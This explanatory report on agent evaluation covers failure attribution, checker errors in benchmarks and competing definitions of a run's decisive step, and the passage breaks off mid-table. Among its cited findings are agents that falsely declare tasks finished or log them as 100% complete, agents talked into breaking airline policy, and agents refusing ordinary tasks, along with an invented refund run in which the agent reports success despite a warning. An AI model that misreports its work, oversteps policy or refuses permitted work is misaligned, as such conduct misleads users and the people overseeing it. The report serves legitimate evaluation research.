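# Attributing an AI agent's evaluation failures to stages of the run

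## What an agent's score measures and what it hides

Failure attribution means finding which part of a failed run by an AI agent caused the failure. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools (such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order system) and reading what they return. Developers test agents on sets of tasks and usually report one number, such as the share of tasks passed. That number is enough to rank two agents, but it gives developers little help in improving either, because a run can go wrong in many ways. The agent may misread the screen, follow a hopeless plan, or fail to notice that its last click did nothing.

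### From a run to a score

An agent works in a loop. It reads the state of its surroundings, decides what to do, calls a tool and uses the result to make its next decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A layer of ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness as a single system under test, so a score applies to the two together.

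A little notation makes the later definitions shorter. Let sₜ stand for the state of the environment just before step t, oₜ for what the agent observes of that state, and aₜ for the action it then takes. The action moves the environment to sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives oₜ₊₁. A run of n actions leaves a record, the trajectory:

τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ)

This record is also called a transcript or trace. It contains observations and actions but not the states themselves, and an observation can differ from the actual state. For example, a web page may display "Saved" when the server has stored nothing.

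After the run, a checker assigns an outcome y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a coding task, the checker typically runs the project's test suite. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for browser agents that ignores the agent's claims and inspects only the data stored on the website's server. One of its tasks asks the agent to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. The agent fails if it marks only four of them, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message.

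The end-to-end score over m runs is the average of the outcomes, (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ)/m. Some benchmarks repeat each task and count it only if every attempt succeeds. This is a harder test, since an agent that passes 75% of single attempts passes three in a row about 42% of the time, but it still uses only final outcomes. A run of hundreds of steps is therefore reduced to one bit. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, one coding agent fails through a small syntax error and another by deleting an entire branch of the project's code, yet both receive y = 0.

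### The stages of a run

A stage is a kind of work within a run, not a period of time, since an agent may perceive and plan again at every step. It also need not correspond to a separate piece of software. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, defines its stages by function because one model may perform several functions and several components may share one. Its loop consists of perceiving, anticipating, planning, acting and verifying. For diagnosing failed runs, a workable list is perception, planning, tool use, checking and the decision to refuse.

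Suppose a user asks a browser agent to return a pair of headphones. The agent might see the notice "return window closed" beside a different item and think it applies to the headphones. This is a perception error, as is overlooking an error message or imagining a button that does not exist. Or the agent might read the page correctly but try to cancel the order, which the shop does not allow after delivery. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a planning error, in which the agent sees its environment correctly but still cannot form a sound plan.

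The agent can have a sound plan and still call the shop's return function with the wrong order number. This is a tool-use error, and the error taxonomy in *Fara-1.5* (2026) has a category for actions that exist but are called with incorrect arguments.

Checking fails when the agent does not notice that an action had no effect. Yin and colleagues recorded this on a return task after making the website send a forged success message and leave the order unchanged. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted the return, received the message and declared the run finished at step 5 without looking at the order's status. The same agent passed on the unmodified website.

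An agent can fail at the refusal stage by declining the ordinary return or by agreeing to help a thief return goods from a stolen account. Agents differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents on harmful tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused.

Researchers differ on where to draw the boundaries between stages. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a separate category for agents that ignore an unchanged screen, whereas *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) puts agents that assume a failed action succeeded under "cognitive failure", together with bad plans and wrong formulas. Benchmarks also give the stages unequal attention. Only 3 of the 64 that Chen and colleagues examined explicitly score whether the agent verifies its own results. In the rest, poor verification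 lowers the pass rate, if it affects the score at all.

### Equal scores, different repairs

Yin and colleagues ran their browser tasks on websites altered in ways that a competent user could work around. GPT-5.4-mini, which read each page as text, passed 15.2% of the altered tasks, and a version of Opus 4.7 that saw only screenshots passed 15.8%, but the two agents failed in different ways. In 82.7% of its failed runs, GPT-5.4-mini declared the task finished although a required change was missing. The screenshot agent did this in 36.6% of its classified failures, and in 62.6% it never declared the task finished, mostly because it kept repeating an action that was not working. Allowing more steps would probably do little for GPT-5.4-mini, which stops on its own; it needs to re-read the state of the website before stopping. The screenshot agent must first learn to find the controls on the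 page. The failure percentages come from simple rules applied to each trajectory, such as checking for five identical actions in a row, and the rules left some failed runs unclassified. They describe how a run ended, which is good evidence of which stage failed but not proof.

The navigation benchmark *VLAN* (2026) separates two stages within a single model by recording whether it names the obstacle correctly and whether its predicted movement succeeds. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, one of the two weakest models at moving, did neither in 63.4% of runs. In another 23.3%, it named the obstacle correctly but moved wrongly. Better obstacle recognition could do little to fix those runs, though the model may have named the kind of obstacle without knowing where the obstacle was.

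Fixing one cause of failure may not raise an agent's score. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), language models wrote programs to control a robot and revised them after feedback. On a task of hanging up tools, perception errors initially caused 70% of DeepSeek V4's failures. Feedback eliminated these errors, but the remaining failures were all classified as "planning refusals", and the final success rate was no higher than 2%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the feedback had no effect.

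Safety scores have the same weakness. A typical score is the share of risky situations in which the agent took the harmful action. That share can be low because the agent recognises the danger or because it is too incompetent to do any damage. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested phone-using agents at moments when the next tap could be safe or unsafe. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows that it requires a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, tapping "subscribe" is unsafe, and going to another page is neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action in 10.4% of cases and AutoGLM 9B in 9.5%, which makes the two look equally harmless. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. In the other 71.5%, AutoGLM did nothing useful. It might well take more unsafe actions if it became better at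 operating a phone.

The gap between harm and refusal can be just as wide in text. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that the model GPT-6-Luna produced a harmful success on 2.7% of explicitly harmful requests and refused 46.0%. DrugAgent, a research agent compared with that model as a baseline, had a harmful success rate of 1.3% and refused 8.7%. In about 90% of cases, DrugAgent neither refused in recognisable words nor succeeded in doing harm.

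Conversely, a low ability score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill, because a refusal counts as a failed task. The case study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking challenges by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these attempts from failures caused by a lack of skill.

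Agents with equal pass rates can also behave differently under pressure. Kirgis and colleagues compared agents on simulated airline customer service, counting the tasks that each agent passed on all five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed roughly the same number, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often. The comparison covers 13 tasks and relies on a language model's reading of the runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratio.

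### Graders and agreement between labellers

Finding the faulty stage means reading the trajectory, which a person or a grader can do. A grader is a language model that receives a trajectory with instructions to diagnose it. OpenAI's developer documentation has the developer select a recorded trace, write a grader with its criteria, run it, and use the resulting annotations to see where the agent made mistakes. Many papers say "judge" instead, and Anthropic uses "grader" for any scoring logic, including unit tests, so its term also covers checkers. In this report, a checker decides whether a run passed, and a grader explains why it failed. A language model can do either job, but may do it badly. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as checkers of computer-using agents and found that the models too often accepted runs in which the agent wrongly announced success.

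To find out whether a grader's labels deserve trust, researchers compare them with a person's, and they compare people with one another in the same way. The plain percentage of agreement flatters everyone when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels without looking at the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

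Two people might sort 100 failed runs into "planning" and "tool use", each choosing "planning" 90 times, and agree on 86 runs. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the runs, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, which is poor. Tang and colleagues had two experts label 158 agent outputs safe, unsafe or neither. The experts agreed on a similar share, 86.1%, but kappa was 0.781 because their labels were spread more evenly over three classes, so chance alone would have produced only about 37% agreement.

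No single kappa value is good enough everywhere, because kappa depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. The chance term is itself an estimate, and statisticians have proposed alternatives to Cohen's version, including Gwet's model, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* examines. Most importantly, kappa measures agreement rather than correctness, so two labellers who share a mistaken idea of what counts as a planning error can still get a high kappa.

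### How the problem took shape

Engineers were tracing failures to their sources long before language-model agents existed. Root-cause analysis of modular software identifies the module that produced a fault, and a conventional program often throws an exception, an error report issued at the point where it broke. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent can instead fail silently, and that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has long faced a similar difficulty called credit assignment. A game of chess, for example, ends in a single win or loss, and the learner must work out which of its moves deserve the credit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the present formulation in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They observed that developers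 were already repeating a cycle of evaluation, diagnosis and repair, but still did the diagnosis by hand. They proposed automating this step with methods that take the failed trajectory of a team of agents and identify the agent and step responsible. They also released Who&When, a dataset of failed runs labelled by hand, for testing such methods. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts the methods that followed into four families. One compares successful with failed runs, much as software engineers look for lines of code that execute mainly when a program fails. The others prompt a language model, train one for the purpose, or intervene in the run. The problem remains open, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still describes tracing by hand as prohibitively expensive and language-model judges as unreliable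 on long trajectories.

There are three main ways to diagnose a single failed run. In human annotation, people read the trajectory and mark the step and stage at fault. In automated grading, software does this instead. In counterfactual replay, an experimenter restores the run to an earlier state, changes one step and lets the agent continue, to see whether the outcome changes. Annotation and grading produce a judgement about the cause, while replay tests a suspected cause but requires running the agent again.

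## Checking that a recorded failure is the agent's own

Annotation, grading and replay all start from a run the checker marked as failed, but the checker can be wrong. A person who diagnoses a run that actually succeeded will probably still find a "faulty" step, because most long runs contain a detour or a clumsy action. Evaluators therefore need to sort the recorded failures before diagnosing any of them.

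In a genuine failure, the agent had a fair chance at the task and did not do it. In a false negative, the agent did the task but the checker rejected the run. Checkers also make the opposite mistake, a false positive or false pass, when they accept a run in which the agent did not do the task. A broken task is one that no agent could complete as released, for example because a website has closed. An infrastructure error, such as a crashed virtual machine, spoils a single run of a task that is otherwise sound. Some records contain too little evidence to tell why the run was marked as a failure.

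### An audit of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit from July 2026, covers 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. Where the two human groups agreed, their label stood, and a majority vote settled the other reviewed runs. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had chosen.

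Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. Sixteen (10.7%) were false negatives, and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks. The auditors counted environments that blocked the agent as broken tasks. Another five runs (3.3%) remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts | False negative | Broken task | Unclear | Genuine | Failures audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
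| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 23 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with visual tasks) | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 23 |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| All | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 | 150 |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for unrelated reasons. WebArena's checker matches answers against stored text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent looking for a restaurant got an error on DuckDuckGo and then, on Google, a CAPTCHA, which is a test meant to keep out bots. OSWorld's checkers inspect the final state of a virtual machine, and they failed to recognize eight valid solutions that used unexpected methods. One OSWorld task required the battery level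 of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The rates for single benchmarks are rough. WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 14%. WebArena's could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The 95% interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The measured rate also depends on the labeller. On the 104 runs that all four labellers covered, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts to be wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% to be wrong, and the other human group 20.2%. This set includes every run on which the models disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how much labellers differ on ordinary runs.

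When the auditors removed screenshots from the evidence, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 then detected 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10. Evaluators who keep only text logs might therefore miss about two in five of the false negatives they could otherwise find, and may then diagnose errors in successful runs.

### Where the genuine failures began

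The auditors then attributed each of the 122 genuine failures to the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful. Checking and feedback accounted for 48 runs (39.3%). In 36 of these the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, in eight it stopped too early, and in four it skipped a check or did one incorrectly. Planning accounted for 43 runs (35.2%). In 20 of these the agent looped, in 18 it violated the task's instructions, and in five it relied on features that did not exist. Another 17 runs (13.9%) failed at execution and grounding, which covers clicking the wrong control, passing invalid arguments to a tool and losing information from earlier steps. The auditors could not settle on a group for eight runs, and six did not fit any group.

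Loops and actions with no effect can look identical in a recording. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". The auditors call repetition a planning failure if the agent cannot come up with another strategy, and a checking failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action changed nothing. They classified the WorkArena run as a checking failure.

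This rule determines the stage of 56 of the 122 runs. If the auditors had counted all 56 as checking failures, checking would account for 56% of genuine failures and planning for 19%. If they had counted them all as planning failures, planning would account for 65% and checking for 10%. Execution errors would be a minority either way, but the order of the two largest stages depends on the rule.

The two models agreed much better on whether an agent had failed than on why. Their kappa was 0.71 for verdicts (0.60 without screenshots) and 0.41 for diagnoses of the genuine failures. A verdict mostly requires comparing the result with the instructions, while a diagnosis also requires judging what the agent was trying to do. The 39.3% and 35.2% are therefore less reliable than the 15.3%, even before allowing for the small sample.

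### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and the checker records 60 failures. If the audit's rates apply, 60 × 10.7% ≈ 6.4 of those failures are really passes, and 60 × 4.7% ≈ 2.8 come from broken tasks that should leave the total. The corrected score is

(40 + 6.4) / (100 − 2.8) = 46.4 / 97.2 ≈ 47.7%

About two more failures would be unclear, which leaves roughly 49 of the original 60 to diagnose.

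This correction can only raise the score, because the audit sampled no runs that the benchmarks had scored as passes. Any false passes among the 40 would lower the score. If 7.5 of them (about 19%) were false, the corrected score would be back at 40%. It would match the original score only by coincidence, since the checker would have misjudged about 14 runs.

A second human review found a similar rate of false negatives. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the recorded failures of GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena under four setups. It reversed 47 of 468 failure verdicts (10.0%), which raised the four scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Like the first review, it did not examine the recorded passes. Two setups had tied at 49 passes, and one of them gave the agent written guidance on procedures. After the review, the setup with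 guidance had 61 passes and the other had 58. A difference of three tasks is too small to show that the guidance helped, but the checker had wrongly failed more runs in the setup with guidance than in the other.

A review like this needs strict rules, or reviewers will excuse failures that are the agent's own. Gan and colleagues relied first on the state of the environment, then on screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. They used the agent's own notes only as supporting evidence, which was sensible, since seven of the 102 failed runs they examined in the best-scoring setup had notes that recorded the task as 100% complete. They accepted equivalent wording and harmless extra text, but not half-finished forms. One agent entered the right dates for a sales report but stopped before running it, so they still counted the run as a failure.

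Answers in the wrong format are harder to classify. Gan and colleagues reversed a failure if the answer was right and only a narrow output rule had rejected it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, treat a wrong format as a true failure if the task specified the format. Both positions are reasonable, and a benchmark can largely avoid the dispute by stating its format clearly. *WebArena Verified*, a revision of all 812 WebArena tasks, does this by requiring structured answers with explicit status codes. It also replaces substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, and checks the website's stored data when a task should change it. These changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent tested. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the status codes replace a catch-all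 "N/A" for tasks that cannot be done, so an agent has to report whether it found nothing or lacked permission.

### False passes

Evidence on false passes is more scattered, and much of it comes from deliberately giving checkers wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that even an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. The requests in those tasks break the airline's rules, and the checker only confirms that the database has not changed. WebArena, which wrongly failed five of 23 audited runs, also passes runs that it should fail. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in its checker inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

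In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. For each of 146 tasks, they ran the reference solution, an empty run, near-misses that omitted one step or slightly changed one argument, and harmless variants of the correct solution. The checker judged all of these correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53% of the near-misses. On the remaining 24, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, and the empty run earned full marks on 23 of them. The checker never rejected a harmless variant, so every error the test found was a false pass.

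Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to look for defects in the checkers of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. Of the 158 suspected defects that a second model could not refute, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One checker gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". These counts don't measure how often agents make the mistakes that a lenient checker would accept, so a benchmark with many lenient checkers could still have few false passes.

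Sometimes the checker relies on a false message. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a clinical benchmark whose tool returns a success message for each change to a record, although by design the tool changes nothing. The checker accepts this message as evidence, so a pass means only that the agent sent the expected request.

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports error rates on ordinary runs for a language model used as a checker. Its false-positive rate, the share of failed runs that it accepted, was 15.4% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, which tests agents on scientific software. The share of accepted runs that are failures can be much higher. On ScienceBoard it was 57.1%, because only about a quarter of all runs had succeeded. The correction in the previous section starts from the recorded passes, so it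 requires the share of accepted runs that are failures, not the false-positive rate.

Better checker design can reduce false positives. The system proposed in *VeriCUA* can withhold a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. It halved the false-positive rate on OSWorld to 13.9% but gave a verdict on only 78% of runs, leaving the rest for a person to read. The checker in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) matches each requirement of a task with the most relevant screenshots. Its reported false-positive rates are 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older model-based checkers.

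Some checkers are too strict instead. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests agents on reviving old software, lists 28 defects found while building its checkers, of which 24 made a checker reject correct work and only two made one accept incorrect work. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that errors in the two directions cancel out, and the safest course is to review a sample of passes with the same procedure as the failures. False passes also distort the stage results. Runs that look finished are probably the easiest to pass by mistake, so a lenient checker is likely to hide many cases in which the agent stopped without checking its work.

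### Broken tasks and infrastructure errors

Broken tasks can make up a large part of a benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, while their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). A stable ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing an agent, but someone diagnosing failures could have spent days explaining errors that the tasks had caused.

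Tasks also break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Other tasks had wrong stored answers from the start. The developers of the agent *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks by hand, including one whose stored answer was 24 orders when there were 21. Grading against that answer would fail an agent that correctly answered 21 and pass one that answered 24.

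The easiest way to find broken tasks is to run a known correct solution through the checker. If it fails, the fault lies in the task, the checker or the evaluator's setup. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking into easy tasks that agents consistently fail. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* also checks whether failed attempts all go wrong in the same way, a pattern that prompted three investigations in that study. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) automates part of the search by giving a language model the task's definition and, where available, the agent's program and the evaluation log. Experts still have to confirm what the model flags. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified software, an agent can establish that a task is impossible by submitting a machine-checked proof that no program could meet the specification.

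When a run hits an infrastructure error, the evaluator must decide what was within the agent's control. Rosset and colleagues do not penalise an agent's conduct for CAPTCHAs, login pages it has no password for, or out-of-stock products, although they still count the run as unsuccessful for the user. They do penalise giving up after a single failed attempt. If an agent meets an error page and never tries another route, the failure may therefore be the agent's own, even though the error was real.

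Once evaluators have identified infrastructure errors, they usually exclude them and report how many there were. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, count errors attributable to the agent as failures, while infrastructure errors reduce only the coverage, the share of planned runs that yielded a result. *Web$hell* (2026) reports its WebArena score on 789 of the 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that could not be downloaded. Zhang and colleagues had to drop a much larger share, 33 of the 66 tasks they set up from Terminal-Bench 4.0, mostly because the reference solution failed or produced no verdict on their machines. A score on the remaining 33 may not represent the whole benchmark.

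Exclusions should not depend on whether the agent passed. If evaluators look for server faults only among the failures and rerun the affected tasks, the agent gets a second chance at tasks it failed but never risks losing one it passed. A fairer rule is to exclude or rerun every run whose log shows a given fault. Evaluators must likewise remove broken tasks from the totals of every agent being compared, including agents that passed them.

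Some infrastructure effects never appear as errors. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. An agent that runs out of memory or time on a small machine may seem to have planned badly. Terminal-Bench recalibrated time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and fewer runs now end in timeouts and errors. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceeded the output length limit. Evaluators should still count refusals as failures, because the agent itself decides to refuse.

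## Defining the step that caused the failure

After setting aside false negatives and broken tasks, evaluators can ask which step caused each remaining failure. This is often unclear because runs tend to contain several errors, many of which do no lasting harm. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of successful runs on Terminal-Bench recovered from at least one error. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful research runs contained errors. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) marked every error in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of web and file agents, and counted 295, or almost seven per run. Researchers need a rule for deciding which error caused the failure, and the rules they have proposed give different answers.

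An invented run helps to compare these rules. A customer wants to return $120 headphones after the return deadline. The shop's current policy deducts 10% from refunds for late returns, so the correct refund is $108. An outdated policy still online promises a full refund.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the request and the order |
| 2 | It opens the outdated policy |
| 3 | It searches the help pages for refund instructions, and the results include the current policy |
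| 4 | It ignores the current policy and opens the instructions |
| 5 | It looks up the price, $120 |
| 6 | It calculates a refund of $120 |
| 7 | It issues the refund, which nobody can reverse |
| 8 | It checks the payment, and the system returns a warning that the amount is too high |
| 9 | It tells the customer that the refund is complete |
| 10 | It declares the task finished |

The calculation at step 6 is correct under the outdated policy. The checker expects $108, finds $120 and fails the run.

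### The decisive error

The best-known definition comes from the Who&When dataset. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Take a failed run τ, with outcome y(τ) = 0. Replace the mistaken action aₜ with a correct one, leave all earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Then

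D(t) = 1 if y(τ) = 0 and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1, and D(t) = 0 otherwise

A run can contain several decisive errors, and the definition takes the earliest:

t* = min { t : D(t) = 1 }

In a team of agents, the responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. In the refund run, t* is 2. If the agent had opened the current policy and made no further mistakes, it would have refunded $108.

The definition's weak point is how it adjusts the later actions. Because it doesn't require anyone to run τ⁽ᵗ⁾, an annotator imagines it, and D(t) records a judgement about what would have happened. The definition also assumes that the imagined continuation is free of errors, although the real agent might have made other mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) keeps this assumption in its own version of the definition.

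Taken literally, the formula always makes the first mistake the decisive one, even if the agent fixed it two steps later. The run is still on course until that mistake, so if the task is possible at all, correcting it and every later mistake must lead to success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues clearly intend something narrower, since they point out that some mistakes do not cause failure. They had annotators look for the most severe mistakes, but acknowledge that severity can be subtle and even subjective. In practice, the label depends on the annotator's sense of severity as well as on the formula.

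### Unrepaired, unrecoverable and inevitable

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which the agents have not repaired by the end of the run. Steps that merely carry out or reveal an existing error do not count. In the refund run, the answer is again step 2, because steps 6 and 7 only apply the outdated policy. If the agent had instead opened the current policy at step 4, calculated $108 and then paid the wrong customer, it would have repaired the error from step 2, and the payment would be the root cause.

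Repairs can also be partial. In one of the benchmark's travel-planning runs, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay. The team later corrected its budget for food and activities but not the hotel total, so the root cause remained step 73, where the agent had misread the prices. Across the benchmark's 1,140 failed runs, a median of 48 steps followed the root cause, so an evaluator who reads only the end of a log would usually miss it.

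Barke and colleagues look for the first unrecoverable failure, and illustrate the difference with a run from Who&When. The original label was step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not access the documents it needed. The agent directing the team later gave the job to a file-reading agent, so Barke and colleagues judged that the team had recovered. They chose step 33, where the file-reading agent tried to open a file at an invented location. The two groups of annotators chose the same step in only 16 of the 44 runs they both labelled. Some of this difference probably reflects ordinary disagreement between annotators, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

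"Unrecoverable" can mean that the agent did not recover or that it could not have. The annotators worked backward from the end of each run to the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, which is step 2 in the refund run. But the agent could still have recovered until it sent the money, so the first error it could not have recovered from is step 7. The annotation procedure is therefore close to the LongRCA rule, while the wording of the definition suggests the second, stricter meaning.

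*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses that stricter idea in its benchmark, TraceElephant. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. In the refund run, this is step 7.

This definition is closely related to the one in Who&When. In the refund run, correcting any one of four wrong steps (2, 4, 6 and 7) and then continuing without errors would have saved the run. Who&When selects step 2, the first of the four. The definition above selects step 7, because no later correction could have prevented the failure. In general, the two definitions select the first and last steps at which a correction could have prevented the failure.

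Most tasks don't contain an irreversible payment. A coding agent can usually undo its work until it submits its answer or runs out of steps, so a literal reading of "inevitable" would place the responsible step at the end of many runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid this by considering each component's role. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, they attribute the failure to the verifier, whose job was to catch such errors. But a later agent might still have corrected the fact, so this rule changes the formal definition.

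It can also be hard to establish by experiment whether a run was recoverable. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 200 erroneous states from attempts at mathematics problems. They had a larger model continue from each state and also try again from before the error. They called a state recoverable if at least half of the continuations succeeded, and irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter did but at least half of the fresh attempts succeeded. Of the 200 states, 65 were recoverable, 34 were irreversible but avoidable, and 101 met neither definition.

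### Three markers for one failure

Zhao and colleagues mark three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, the lock-in point after which they see no successful recovery, and the first observable sign that something is wrong. They applied these markers to 1,184 failed runs by seven models working on a command line.

In one of these runs, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed silently. The agent took the empty output for success and built a website in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error at step 2 and lock-in at step 6, when the agent committed to the wrong folder. The first observable sign came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

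The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and an observable sign by about step 16. In 39.1% of runs, the decisive error left no step for recovery, so it makes little difference whether the label marks the decisive error or lock-in. In 43.9%, the decisive error left at least three steps for recovery, and in 239 runs it left more than ten, so the choice of definition can change the labeled step substantially.

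A failure can be locked in without being inevitable. Zhao and colleagues call these runs only "empirically unrecoverable" because they saw no recovery but cannot show that none was possible. The agent could presumably have moved its website to the right folder at step 22. It can also be hard to identify the step where lock-in occurs. In the refund run, it could be step 4, after which the agent never reconsiders the policy, or step 7, when the money is sent. The first observable sign is the warning at step 8.

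Agents received error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Before recovery became impossible, they responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Marking only the original error would hide this difference, which is a good reason to record missed warnings too, even if the main label is based on the original error.

### Measuring the loss

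The definitions so far all rely on someone's reading of the run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead restarted the agent many times from different points in a failed run and counted how often it succeeded. Let V(hₜ) be the agent's probability of success if it continues from the history after step t with its remaining budget of steps. The loss at step t is

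Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. In a failed run, V starts at p, the agent's usual pass rate for the task, and ends at zero, so the losses add up to p. Dividing a step's loss, Δₜ, by p gives that step's share of the responsibility. The point of no return is the first step from which V stays below 15% with high statistical confidence.

Suppose the refund agent usually passes this task 80% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 60% after step 2, to 30% after step 4, to 25% after step 6 and to zero after step 7. The largest loss, 30 points, comes at step 4, where the agent misses its best opportunity to find the current policy. Step 4 therefore has 37.5% of the responsibility, step 7 about 31%, step 2 25% and step 6 about 6%. Shen and colleagues call a failure "erosion" when no single step accounts for half of the loss, as in this example, and a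 "cliff" when one does.

The definitions now give four different answers for a single run:

| Definition | Step in the refund run |
|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 2 |
| Earliest unrepaired error (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 2 |
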